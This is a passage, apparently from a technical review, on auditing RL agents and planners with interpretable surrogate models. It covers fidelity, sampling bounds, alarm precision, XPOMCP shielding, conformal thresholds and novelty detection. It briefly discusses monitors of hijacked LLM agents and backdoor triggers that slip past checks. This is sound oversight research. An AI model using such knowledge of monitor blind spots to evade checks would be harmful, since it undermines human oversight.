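States from the agent's runs are the default when the agent stays in control, because they show how often the surrogate will disagree with it in ordinary operation. If the surrogate might take over, states from its own runs also matter, and the same tree can score much lower on them. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) uses separate notation for the distribution of situations in the reference records and the distribution of those the distilled model reaches when it runs freely.

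Deliberately varied states can cover conditions that neither policy would often meet. For example, an engineer might add snow, pedestrians or stickers to a simulation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used a milder approach when fitting their surrogates. They grouped the agent's states into clusters, chose clusters with equal probability, and added a little random noise to the continuous inputs. This stopped frequently visited regions, such as those near the starting position, from dominating. However, an average over varied states depends on the mix the engineer chose. Raising the share of states with pedestrians from 5% to 50% lowered tree B's score by 45 percentage points, although neither the tree nor the robot changed. It is therefore better to report a separate figure for each kind of state, along with the number of states behind it.

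No formula for comparing the surrogate with the agent can make up for states missing from the records. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) constructs a two-step task in which one possible sequence of states is never recorded. As a result, a bad policy scores at least as well as a good one on every recorded run, under a broad class of divergence measures.

### High fidelity with poor performance, and the reverse

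Bewley traces the conflict between fidelity and performance to an argument that Zhou made in 2004 about rules extracted from neural networks. For a classifier, write f for the original model, g for the surrogate, h for the correct answer and ℓ for the loss. Then

fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(g(x), f(x))] and accuracy = 1 − E[ℓ(g(x), h(x))].

When the original model gets an input wrong, the surrogate faces a fidelity–accuracy dilemma, because it can either copy the mistake or correct it. Most agent tasks have no list of correct actions, so return takes the place of accuracy. Bewley argues that people should pursue only one goal, either return if the surrogate will replace the agent or fidelity if it will help people understand the agent. In Bewley's view, return is the wrong test for a surrogate of the second kind because it isn't meant to perform the task.

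In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) found cases where a surrogate's agreement with the agent was a poor guide to how well the surrogate played. Their method, SILVER, scores how much each input contributed to the agent's choices and uses the scores to look for states on the boundary between two actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression matched an agent trained with the PPO algorithm in 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree matched an agent trained with DQN in only 54.7% of states but outscored it.

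Some of the tree's mismatches may have been harmless, because several of Road Runner's 18 actions could have much the same effect in a given state. The surrogates also had very little data, which could explain much of the disagreement in Road Runner. The method finds one boundary state for each pair of actions, so it fitted the surrogates on 36 states in Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and on 153 in Road Runner.

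More data does not remove the conflict, though. In ReShap, the later version of the method, Qian and colleagues fitted surrogates on every state from the agents' recorded runs. The logistic regression still kept only 74.1% of the PPO agent's score in Ms. Pac-Man, while a tree kept nearly all of it. By Bewley's argument, the logistic regression that nearly doubled the lunar-landing agent's score is a worrying surrogate for a safety check, because it left out whatever made the agent perform badly, which may be what an engineer needs to find.

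Higher fidelity can even come with worse performance among surrogates of the same kind. Bewley recounts an earlier experiment with trees that copied car-driving policies. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of held-out decisions, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a network with the same architecture and found that, as they added data, the copy matched the original more closely but became less accurate. When the original was a group of three networks, accuracy rose slightly along with fidelity, which makes sense because the copy had more to gain. For distilled language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance.

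Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train for fidelity directly. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return U that the surrogate earns:

U − η (π\*(a|s) − π(a|s))²,

where η sets how much fidelity counts. After each round of fitting, it keeps the new surrogate only if this score improves. They tested it on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. With three soldiers on each side, FIPE's trees matched the agent in 89.3% of decisions, against 71.7% for DAgger and 66.0% for VIPER. They also won more often, with a win rate of 87.7% against 77.2% and 77.8%.

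With eight soldiers on each side, the method helped much less:

| Surrogate | Matching actions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| FIPE tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE nearest-neighbour model | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |

These five surrogates differ in fidelity by at most 2.6 percentage points, but one loses nearly every battle and another wins most. Adding a penalty for mismatches evidently did not overcome the limits on what a tree can express. FIPE also still rewards winning, so it is the kind of compromise Bewley advises against. Someone who wants a surrogate only for comparison could leave out U and keep the penalty.

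### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the engineer compares the tree with the robot in n states and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is p and the states are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A sample of 10,000 states with no disagreements is therefore consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 0.03%. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, that could mean one disagreement every five or six minutes. One disagreement in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

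The limit holds only for the distribution that the sample came from. Suppose a yellow sticker is in view in one state out of 100,000. A sample of 10,000 states then has about a 90% chance of including no stickers, and the engineer would need about 300,000 states for a 95% chance of including at least one. Putting stickers in front of the robot takes far fewer states. A sample of 1,000 independent sticker states with no disagreements would limit the disagreement rate in such states to 0.3%. But this only works if the engineer thinks of testing stickers, and the trigger of a real backdoor could be anything.

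The calculation also fails if the engineer used the same states to fit the tree, or fitted 20 trees and reported the one with a clean result.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because successive states of one trip are nearly identical. A three-second wait at a red light produces 30 states, and if the tree and the robot agree in the first, they will almost certainly agree in the other 29. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of states per trip and ρ is the correlation between disagreements in two states of the same trip. With ten trips of 1,000 states each and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 states count as about 99 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

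A clean sample contains no disagreements from which to estimate ρ, so the cautious approach is to count trips instead of states. At 95% confidence, ten clean trips still allow up to 26% of all trips to contain a disagreement, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound assumes the trips are independent, which they may not be if they all took place on the same street in the same weather.

For a given number of comparisons, it is therefore better to take a few states from each of many runs than every state from a few. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* does this for a robot arm. It ran the original policy on 600 test problems and kept each time step with a probability of 0.005, which left 576 states, or about one per problem. It then dropped 69 of these because the original policy had failed to produce a plan in at least one of the 200 attempts there.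 This kept the number of actions per state equal, but a safety check especially needs to include states where the agent sometimes fails.

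## Turning disagreements into an alarm

Suppose a robot makes 100,000 decisions and 10 of them are dangerous. Its surrogate disagrees with it on 9 of those 10 and on 5% of the rest. If every disagreement sets off an alarm, an engineer gets 9 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, for a precision of about 0.2%. At one minute per alarm, checking them all takes about two working weeks.

The AUC does not show this problem. It is 0.925 here (counting ties as half) because the surrogate disagrees with the agent far more often in dangerous states than in harmless ones. But harmless states outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones.

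A disagreement score helps if dangerous disagreements tend to score higher than harmless ones. Suppose the engineer flags only disagreements that score above a threshold, which keeps 8 of the dangerous ones and 1 in 50 of the harmless ones. There are then about 108 alarms, with a precision of about 7%. The engineer can check them in under two hours, but misses two dangerous decisions instead of one.

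In general, if a share π of decisions is dangerous, and the check flags a share r of the dangerous ones and a share f of the harmless ones, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With π = 0.01% and r = 80%, half of the alarms are real only if f is about 0.008%, or 8 false alarms in 100,000 decisions. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this point about programs that watch computer systems for intruders, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is their limiting factor.

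Monitors of AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of language-model agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. But when attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended heavily on the mix of harmless runs, because several detectors flagged hard harmless runs more often than ordinary ones.

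### An expert's rule with blanks

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, tested a disagreement score. Their agent, POMCP, is a planner with no neural network. It cannot fully observe its state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Before each decision it simulates many possible futures from that belief and picks the action with the best average result. Its policy is hard to read because it computes actions only for the beliefs it reaches and doesn't produce a general rule.

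In one of their tasks, a robot drives along a path of eight segments, each of which is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot gets only noisy readings of the obstacles. It chooses among three speeds. Driving faster earns more points but causes more collisions, and each collision loses the robot 100 points.

Their method, XPOMCP, begins with an expert who writes a rule with blanks in it. Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the robot's probabilities that the current segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The expert's template for this task is:

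The rule is to drive fast if and only if p₀ ≥ x₁, or p₂ ≤ x₂, or both p₀ ≥ x₃ and p₁ ≥ x₄, where x₁ must be at least 0.9.

A solver then fills in the four blanks from recorded decisions. Each decision to drive fast adds a constraint that the condition should hold, and each decision to go slower adds a constraint that it should not. The solver can break any of these constraints for a penalty of 1, but it can never break the expert's requirement that x₁ ≥ 0.9. It looks for the thresholds with the lowest total penalty and breaks ties by picking those closest to the recorded beliefs. This kind of problem is called MAX-SMT. Apart from the expert's requirements, this is behaviour cloning with a hand-designed surrogate, since the total penalty is the number of mismatches with the agent's records.

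The decisions that still break the filled-in rule are the disagreements. To score one, XPOMCP generates random beliefs that satisfy the rule and finds the one closest to the robot's belief at the time. It measures closeness by the Hellinger distance between two sets of probabilities P and Q,

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √(Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible state in common. For example, the robot once drove fast with the belief (0.335, 0.331, 0.334), so it had practically no idea what lay ahead. One of the conditions in the filled-in rule was p₂ ≤ 0.013. The closest belief that satisfies the rule is about (0.497, 0.490, 0.013), at a distance of 0.35. XPOMCP flags a decision if the distance is at least some threshold τ.

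Mazzi and colleagues treat violations close to the rule's boundary as approximation error and distant ones as unexpected decisions. A rule with four thresholds leaves out factors that affect the planner's choice, such as the length of the segment and the time elapsed. These factors probably make only a small difference to when driving fast becomes worthwhile, so the mismatches they cause should lie just outside the boundary. They are a much weaker explanation for a robot driving fast when it has no information about what lies ahead.

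However, an omitted input can also have a large effect. At 3 metres per second, the delivery robot's two-second rule makes it stop six metres from an object, far outside the tree's two-metre threshold. Mazzi and colleagues accept that a distant violation may be a decision that the rule's inputs cannot describe. So a violation's distance from the rule helps sort disagreements, but it doesn't prove that the planner made a mistake.

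### Results on Tiger

In Tiger, a standard test problem, an agent faces two doors. It earns 10 points for opening the door with a treasure behind it and loses 100 for opening the one with a tiger. The agent can listen first, which loses it 1 point, but 15% of the time it hears the tiger behind the wrong door. The expert's template has one blank for how sure the agent must be to open a door, which has to be above 0.9, and another for when it should keep listening. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, so Mazzi and colleagues knew which decisions were wrong.

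To cause mistakes, the researchers gave the planner wrong values for the range between the lowest and highest reward, which is actually 110. If the value is too low, the planner can stop exploring too early and settle on an action that only seemed best. This leads to occasional mistakes with no simple pattern. The researchers recorded 50 sets of 1,000 games for each value.

They compared XPOMCP with isolation forest, a general-purpose anomaly detector that splits the data at random and scores each point by how quickly the splits isolate it. The table uses two new measures, F1 and average precision, which both equal 1 for a perfect detector. Both depend on recall, the share of real problems that a detector catches. F1 combines precision P and recall R at one threshold as 2PR/(P + R), while average precision is the detector's precision averaged over different levels of recall.

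| Reward range | Wrong decisions | AUC: XPOMCP / forest | Average precision: XPOMCP / forest | F1: XPOMCP / forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.993 / 0.964 | 0.986 / 0.057 | 0.979 / 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 / 0.992 | 0.999 / 0.539 | 0.999 / 0.771 |
| 40 | 23.7% | 0.995 / 0.675 | 0.987 / 0.333 | 0.980 / 0.437 |

The first row shows the base-rate problem again. The forest had a high AUC of 0.964, but nearly all of its alarms were false. Part of this gap comes from the coarse grid used in the comparison. For the share of decisions the forest should flag, 100 settings were tried, spread evenly between 0 and 50%. The steps were about half a percentage point, over ten times the true error rate in that row. The best setting flagged 1% of decisions when 0.04% were wrong, so at least 24 of every 25 alarms had to be false. A finer grid might have improved the forest's result.

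The F1 scores are also a best case for both methods, because Mazzi and colleagues picked the thresholds using labelled mistakes. The AUC and average precision don't depend on that choice.

Adding a distance threshold to plain disagreement removed the false alarms in one recording with the reward range set to 40. Of 2,659 decisions, 1,058 broke the rule, and raising an alarm for each of them would have given a precision of 60%. With a threshold of τ = 0.045, XPOMCP flagged 637 of them, which were exactly the wrong decisions. The violations fell into three groups, with distances near 0, 0.15 and 0.4. In one example from the nearest group, the agent listened when it was 84.71% sure, against a limit of 84.70%. Examples from the other two groups include opening a door when 86% sure and when only 50% sure, although the rule required 96.6%.

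### Results on the driving robot

The driving task has 6,561 possible combinations of segment difficulties, too many for an exact solution. Mazzi and colleagues set the reward range to 90 instead of 103 and recorded 100 runs with 3,500 decisions. With the thresholds the solver filled in, the rule is to drive fast if p₀ ≥ 0.910, if p₂ ≤ 0.013, or if both p₀ ≥ 0.838 and p₁ ≥ 0.132.

Thirty-three decisions violated this rule, and XPOMCP flagged 4 of them at τ = 0.1. The table lists the most notable violations. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) gives the chance of a collision at high speed as 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed segment and 25% in a heavily obstructed one. The last column shows these figures weighted by the robot's beliefs.

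| Decision | Clear | Lightly obstructed | Heavily obstructed | Distance | Flagged | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.353 | yes | 12.9% |
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.461 | 0.278 | 0.309 | yes | 12.8% |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.198 | 0.131 | 0.172 | yes | 7.3% |
| 4 | 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.094 | 0.139 | yes | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.196 | 0.029 | 0.041 | no | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.127 | 0.041 | 0.035 | no | 4.8% |
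| 32 | 0.853 | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.011 | no | 4.3% |
| 33 | 0.826 | 0.160 | 0.014 | 0.011 | no | 4.4% |

In decisions 1 and 2, the robot drove fast while very uncertain about what was ahead. In decisions 3 and 4, its belief was that the segment was probably clear, but with much less confidence than the rule requires. The distances drop sharply after decision 4, so any threshold between about 0.05 and 0.13 would have flagged the same four decisions. In this task, ranking the decisions by distance gives almost the same order as ranking them by collision risk, but in general a large distance need not mean a serious mistake.

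This result is weaker evidence than the Tiger result. Mazzi and colleagues chose τ = 0.1 after looking at the distances of violations, and they judged the flagged decisions by hand. Nobody knows how many of the other 3,467 decisions were wrong, so the recall is unknown.

### How much the expert's knowledge contributes

In Tiger, the expert's template contains most of the information needed to find the mistakes. An agent that starts at 50% is 85% sure after hearing one roar and 97% sure after a second roar from the same side, so it makes nearly all its decisions at a few levels of confidence. In the recording described above, the agent wrongly opened doors at about 50% and 86%, and the rule's limit for opening was 96.6%. The expert's requirement of more than 90% rules out these openings before the solver runs. A check that flagged every door opened below 90% confidence would probably have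 done about as well as XPOMCP.

The requirement also stops the rule from copying the mistakes. When 24% of the recorded decisions are wrong, a surrogate fitted only to match them might learn to open doors at 85% confidence, and the disagreements would disappear. XPOMCP's rule is partly a surrogate and partly a specification of correct behaviour, so its results are weak evidence of how well an ordinary distilled tree would do.

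An alarm can also mean that the expert is wrong. Mazzi and colleagues describe a template that mistakenly tells the robot to drive fast only in heavily obstructed segments. XPOMCP then reports many violations, and in the worst of them the robot drives fast when it is 99% sure that the segment is clear. The template is obviously at fault here. A subtler mistake would be harder to spot, and Mazzi and colleagues warn that templates are prone to bias and unusable when nobody knows the structure of the problem in advance.

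The check never flags a decision that satisfies the rule, even if the decision is dangerous. The 2023 version requires the thresholds to keep the collision risk below 5%, and for the same recording it gives the rule "drive fast if p₀ ≥ 0.910 or p₂ ≤ 0.011". But the requirement only covers the belief where p₀ and p₂ both equal their thresholds, while the rule permits driving fast when either condition holds. A robot that is 99% sure that the segment is lightly obstructed satisfies the rule, and its collision risk is about 11%. That is higher than the risk in decisions 3 and 4, both of which XPOMCP flagged. With noisy readings the robot may rarely be that sure, but an engineer should look for such cases before relying on the rule.

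Whether XPOMCP flags a decision also depends on the records used to fit the rule. In a supplement, Mazzi and colleagues fitted the same template to a shorter recording with 350 decisions, and the third condition became much looser: p₀ ≥ 0.714 and p₁ ≥ 0.113. The recording includes a decision with the same belief as decision 4, but its distance is now 0.029 instead of 0.139, so XPOMCP no longer flags it, even though the collision risk is the same. The completely uncertain belief of decision 1 still stands out, at a distance of 0.274. As with trees, it makes sense to refit the rule on several sets of records and see which flags persist.

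Finally, the faults came from a badly set parameter, which makes the planner err at random. Such errors are often far from the rule's boundary. A policy that broke the rule only slightly would stay below the threshold, as decision 5 does with a collision risk of 5.1%.

### Blocking the flagged actions

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) took the next step in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, using the rules to stop the agent from taking such actions. Before the planner starts its simulations, a component called a shield checks each action against the current belief. It allows an action if the template has no rule for it, the belief satisfies the rule, or the belief lies within 0.1 of one that does, and it removes all other actions from the agent's options. If no action is left, the agent takes a safe default, which in Tiger is to listen.

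Blocking the flagged actions tests the flags without requiring knowledge of the correct policy. If the agent's reward rises, at least some of those actions were mistakes. In Tiger with the reward range set to 40, the shield changed 647 decisions and raised the average return from −4.2 to 3.7, which is what the correctly configured planner earns. The shield never intervened when the range was set correctly.

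For the driving robot, Mazzi and colleagues also counted flagged decisions and failed runs, out of 100 runs at each setting:

| Reward range | Flagged decisions | Failed runs | Return without shield | Return with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| 90 | 4 | 1 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| 70 | 51 | 9 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 171 | 31 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The number of flags rises with the number of failures, so it could serve as a rough warning that something is wrong with the planner. The count doesn't show which flags mattered, but the higher returns suggest that many did. The improvement is statistically significant in every row except the last, where the robot also made many mistakes at low and medium speed, which the rule does not cover. In the first row, the shield helped even though the parameter was correct, apparently because the planner's simulations sometimes underestimated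 the risk of driving fast.

Two more tasks gave similar results. In one, a robot collects rocks that may be worthless, and the number of risky collections rose from 0 to 237 as the planner's simulations per decision fell from 32,768 to 2,048. In the other, a robot has to recharge its battery along the way. At the worst setting, XPOMCP flagged 322 decisions, but in 122 of them the robot recharged more than once at the same station, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

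The distance score is only as accurate as the boundary it is measured from. *Active Generation of Logical Rules for POMCP Shielding* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2022) presents a method that fits two versions of the rule. The strict version covers only beliefs at which the planner was recorded taking the action, and the loose version extends as far as the records allow. The method then queries the planner at beliefs between the two until they nearly coincide. It reached its best shielding performance with 10 runs, while passive recording needed 35. A violation that lies between the strict and loose rules is weak evidence, because the records do not determine where the boundary is. Even the improved rules had an F1 of only 0.79 as descriptions of when the robot drives fast, compared with 0.71 for the original method.

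Some shields use no surrogate. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) computes winning regions, the sets of beliefs from which some policy can avoid the forbidden states with certainty. This avoids copying the planner's mistakes, but it is poorly suited to tasks like the driving one, where driving fast always carries some risk.

### Setting a threshold with a known false-alarm rate

Someone checking a new agent usually has no labelled mistakes to tune a threshold on. Records of normal operation are easier to get, and they are enough to control the false-alarm rate f.

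The simplest method is to score the normal records and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceeds it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, do this for customer-service agents that sometimes fail without any error message. Their score measures how far an agent's internal activity is from its activity in trusted runs. With a threshold that lets 10% of good runs raise an alarm, 25% of alarms are real failures if 5% of runs fail, and 6% are if 1% of runs fail. They recommend using the score to decide which runs people should review first. Counting the steps in a run, one of the trivial detectors they tested for comparison, gave an AUC of 0.716, against 0.787 for their score. A disagreement score should also have to beat such baselines.

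Conformal anomaly detection turns the same idea into a guarantee. As Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain, it compares the score of a new state with the scores of n normal calibration states that played no part in fitting the detector:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If the check flags states with p ≤ α, it flags a normal state with probability at most α. A new normal state's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so its chance of landing in the top share α is at most α. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the states carries no information. It holds even with a bad surrogate, but the check will then miss most of the real problems.

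In the example with 100,000 decisions, the engineer wanted to keep 1 in 50 of the harmless disagreements, or 0.1% of all harmless decisions. With n calibration states, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so α = 0.1% requires at least 999 states. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 states, about one set in twenty gives a true rate above 0.3%, which would mean over 300 false alarms instead of 100. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction for relying on a single calibration set, but it misses more real problems.

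An engineer may prefer to control the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus the precision. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m decisions from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k decisions. On average, at most a share α of these flags are false alarms. To flag 10 of the 100,000 decisions with α = 20%, all ten p-values must be at most 10 × 0.2/100,000 = 0.00002. P-values this low require at least 49,999 calibration states, and with exactly that many, each of the ten decisions must score higher than every calibration state. If the surrogate's scores do not separate dangerous decisions from normal ones this well, the procedure will usually flag nothing.

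Individual decisions within a trip are not exchangeable, so here too whole trips are the better unit. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole runs and limits the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. For the delivery robot, an engineer could record the highest score from each normal trip and compare a new trip's highest score with those. With 99 recorded trips, the lowest false-alarm rate this can guarantee is 1 trip in 100. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives a similar guarantee with a threshold that changes during a run, which is useful if high scores are normal at some stages of a task.

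For an agent that runs indefinitely, Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running total of evidence. It starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by, for example, 0.5/√p. This factor is 5 for p = 0.01 and 0.5 for p = 1. If the p-values are distributed as they should be under normal operation, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would bring the total from 1 to 125 and trigger an alarm set at 100. A single p-value of 0.001 would only multiply it by about 16, so this method is better at detecting a lasting change than one dangerous decision.

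All of these guarantees assume that new normal states resemble the calibration states. If the delivery robot's records come from the summer, its scores may rise on the first snowy day even when it does nothing wrong, and false alarms can then exceed the guaranteed rate. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a partial remedy, giving more weight to the calibration states most like the new conditions. This works only if the records include some such states, so it would not help a robot whose records contain no snow.

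## Whether disagreement marks novel states

A robot whose records contain no snow needs a sign that conditions have changed, and disagreement with its surrogate could be one. An engineer who fits a surrogate tree to the robot's decisions checks for mismatches only on the audit states. Many different trees would match the robot about equally well on clear streets, but they may prescribe different actions in snow. If they do, the engineer's tree would keep matching the robot there only by coincidence.

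### Two detectors based on this idea

Student–teacher anomaly detection uses the argument to find defective products in photographs. A network called the teacher turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers. Other networks, the students, learn to reproduce those numbers from images of flawless products only. Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019), in *Uninformed Students*, trained M students and calculated two scores for each patch x:

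e(x) = ‖S̄(x) − T(x)‖² and v(x) = (1/M) Σ ‖Sᵢ(x) − S̄(x)‖²,

where T(x) is the teacher's output after rescaling, Sᵢ(x) is the output of student i, and S̄(x) is the students' average. The first score measures how far the students are from the teacher, and the second how far they are from one another. Both should be higher on a scratch or a dent, because the students never had to fit one.

Bergmann and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark with 15 kinds of objects and materials, measuring how well the high-scoring areas overlapped with the real defects. Their method averaged 0.857, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.640 for a nearest-neighbour method, which measures novelty directly as the distance from each patch to the most similar flawless one. Computing limits may explain some of the gap, since the nearest-neighbour method could only use a sample of the flawless patches.

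The same two scores apply to the ten small trees the engineer fitted to the delivery robot. In snow, the trees differed from one another, so v was high. When the yellow sticker was in view, v was zero but e was high.

Random network distillation (RND) uses a teacher that never learned anything. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it as a way to make agents explore. It works as follows:

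1. Create a network f with random weights and freeze it.
2. Train a second network f̂ to reproduce the outputs of f on the states the agent visits.
3. Score a new state by the error ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The error should be small in states similar to those the agent has visited and larger elsewhere. Burda and colleagues tested this by training f̂ on a mixture of handwritten zeros and another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as they included more examples of that digit. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, an agent that ignored the game's rewards and only sought high-error states found more than half of the rooms.

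An engineer can't interpret the size of an RND score without calibration. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the score is an unnormalised distance, not a count of visits. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the signal also fades as f̂ generalises better.

### How a readable surrogate differs

Burda and colleagues list four possible causes of high prediction error: the predictor has seen few similar examples, the target is partly random, the predictor is too simple or lacks information it needs, or training failed to find the best fit. Only the first indicates novelty. RND avoids a random target because the frozen network always gives the same output for the same state, and it avoids an overly simple predictor because the predictor can have the same structure as the frozen network.

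A readable surrogate, such as a decision tree, can disagree with the agent even in familiar states, because the agent may choose its actions at random and the engineer deliberately keeps the tree simple. If the tree already disagrees with the agent in 5% of familiar states, the rate in novel states has to be considerably higher before anyone can tell the difference. Enlarging the tree lowers this background rate but makes the tree harder to read.

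The frozen network also differs in its output, a long list of numbers that f̂ is very unlikely to match by luck. The delivery robot has only three actions, so a surrogate can easily pick the same one by chance. A random network also responds to almost everything in its input, whereas training teaches a policy to ignore whatever had no effect on its reward. If the colour of the pavement never mattered in training, an unfamiliar colour may not affect the robot's choice.

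### When both models extrapolate in the same way

Student–teacher detectors sometimes fail even with their richer outputs. Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, found that a student structured like its teacher tends to give similar outputs on defects too, so the anomaly score stays low. In their toy problem with a single input, the outputs stayed close outside the training range when the student and teacher each had one hidden layer, but diverged when the student had three.

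Their solution was to make the two networks very different. The teacher is an invertible network, which never gives the same output for two different inputs, and the student is an ordinary one. A tree and a neural network also differ greatly in structure, which should make a tree a better novelty detector than a second network. But a policy is far from invertible because it maps a huge number of states to a few actions, so a strange state often gets the same action as an ordinary one.

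A surrogate that imitates the agent more closely can be worse at detecting novel states. *EfficientAD* (2023) reports that training a student on more normal images can help it match the teacher on defective ones, which makes the defects harder to detect. The method therefore adds a training penalty that discourages the student from matching the teacher on images outside the normal set. An engineer could train a tree with a similar penalty, but the tree would then be wrong about the robot in unfamiliar states by design. Understanding the robot requires a tree that generalises as the robot does, and such a tree would not disagree with the robot in novel states.

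Neural networks also appear to fall back on a default output when an input is very unfamiliar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly different data. The outputs moved towards a constant, usually close to the best output for a network that ignores its input. For a classifier, that best output is the frequency of each label in the training data. They also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

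Kang and colleagues did not study agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain whether the robot would revert to a default action in unfamiliar states. If it did, the default would probably be to drive on, since it does so in 90% of ordinary states. The tree has the same default, because it outputs "drive on" whenever none of its three questions applies. Its four end points divide all possible states into four regions, each of which extends indefinitely into unfamiliar states.

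Suppose that in unfamiliar states the robot drives on 90% of the time regardless of what is ahead, and that the tree always outputs "drive on". They then disagree in 10% of these states. If they disagree in 5% of familiar states, the AUC of disagreement as a novelty detector is

1/2 + (0.10 − 0.05)/2 = 0.525,

which is barely better than guessing. If the robot instead picked one of its three actions at random in unfamiliar states, it would still agree with the tree a third of the time, but the AUC would be about 0.81. The usefulness of the alarm therefore depends heavily on how the robot behaves when it has no relevant training, and the engineer usually does not know that in advance.

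### A trench that raises no alarm

Suppose workers have dug a trench across the pavement and left it without a barrier. Neither the robot's training nor the tree's records included a trench. The distance sensor detects only things that stick up, so it finds nothing within two metres. There is no red light and the battery is at 60%, so the tree outputs "drive on". In the camera image, the trench resembles a dark strip of shadow. The robot has safely crossed many such shadows, so it drives on as well.

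The disagreement score is zero, and so is the value gap, because the two actions are identical. The robot's own Q-value for driving on might be 9.9, as on an empty pavement. If the robot has a 90% chance of falling in, and a fall carries the same penalty as a collision, the true value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. Fitting ten trees would not help if none of them has an input that distinguishes a trench from a shadow, since all ten would output "drive on".

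### When the agent is right and the surrogate is wrong

When an agent and its surrogate disagree in a novel state, the surrogate, rather than the agent, may have failed to generalise. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained the networks to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep.

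To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the opening bracket it matches. The networks did this in their second layer by comparing lists of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step by keeping only the few directions in which those lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

With four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. It had kept information about whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost some of the information about exact depth that the original needed. An engineer who checked the simplified network only on familiar arrangements would have thought it an excellent surrogate and underestimated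 how well the original handled new ones.

A simplified model can also overestimate how well the original generalises. In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the second layer use only the bracket it scored as the best match, instead of a weighted mixture. This version matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

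Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one component that copies words from earlier in the program, the simplified network matched the original's correct predictions for repeated words 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in other programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java code caused no noticeable gap. They suggest this is because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next, so the network depends less on any one feature.

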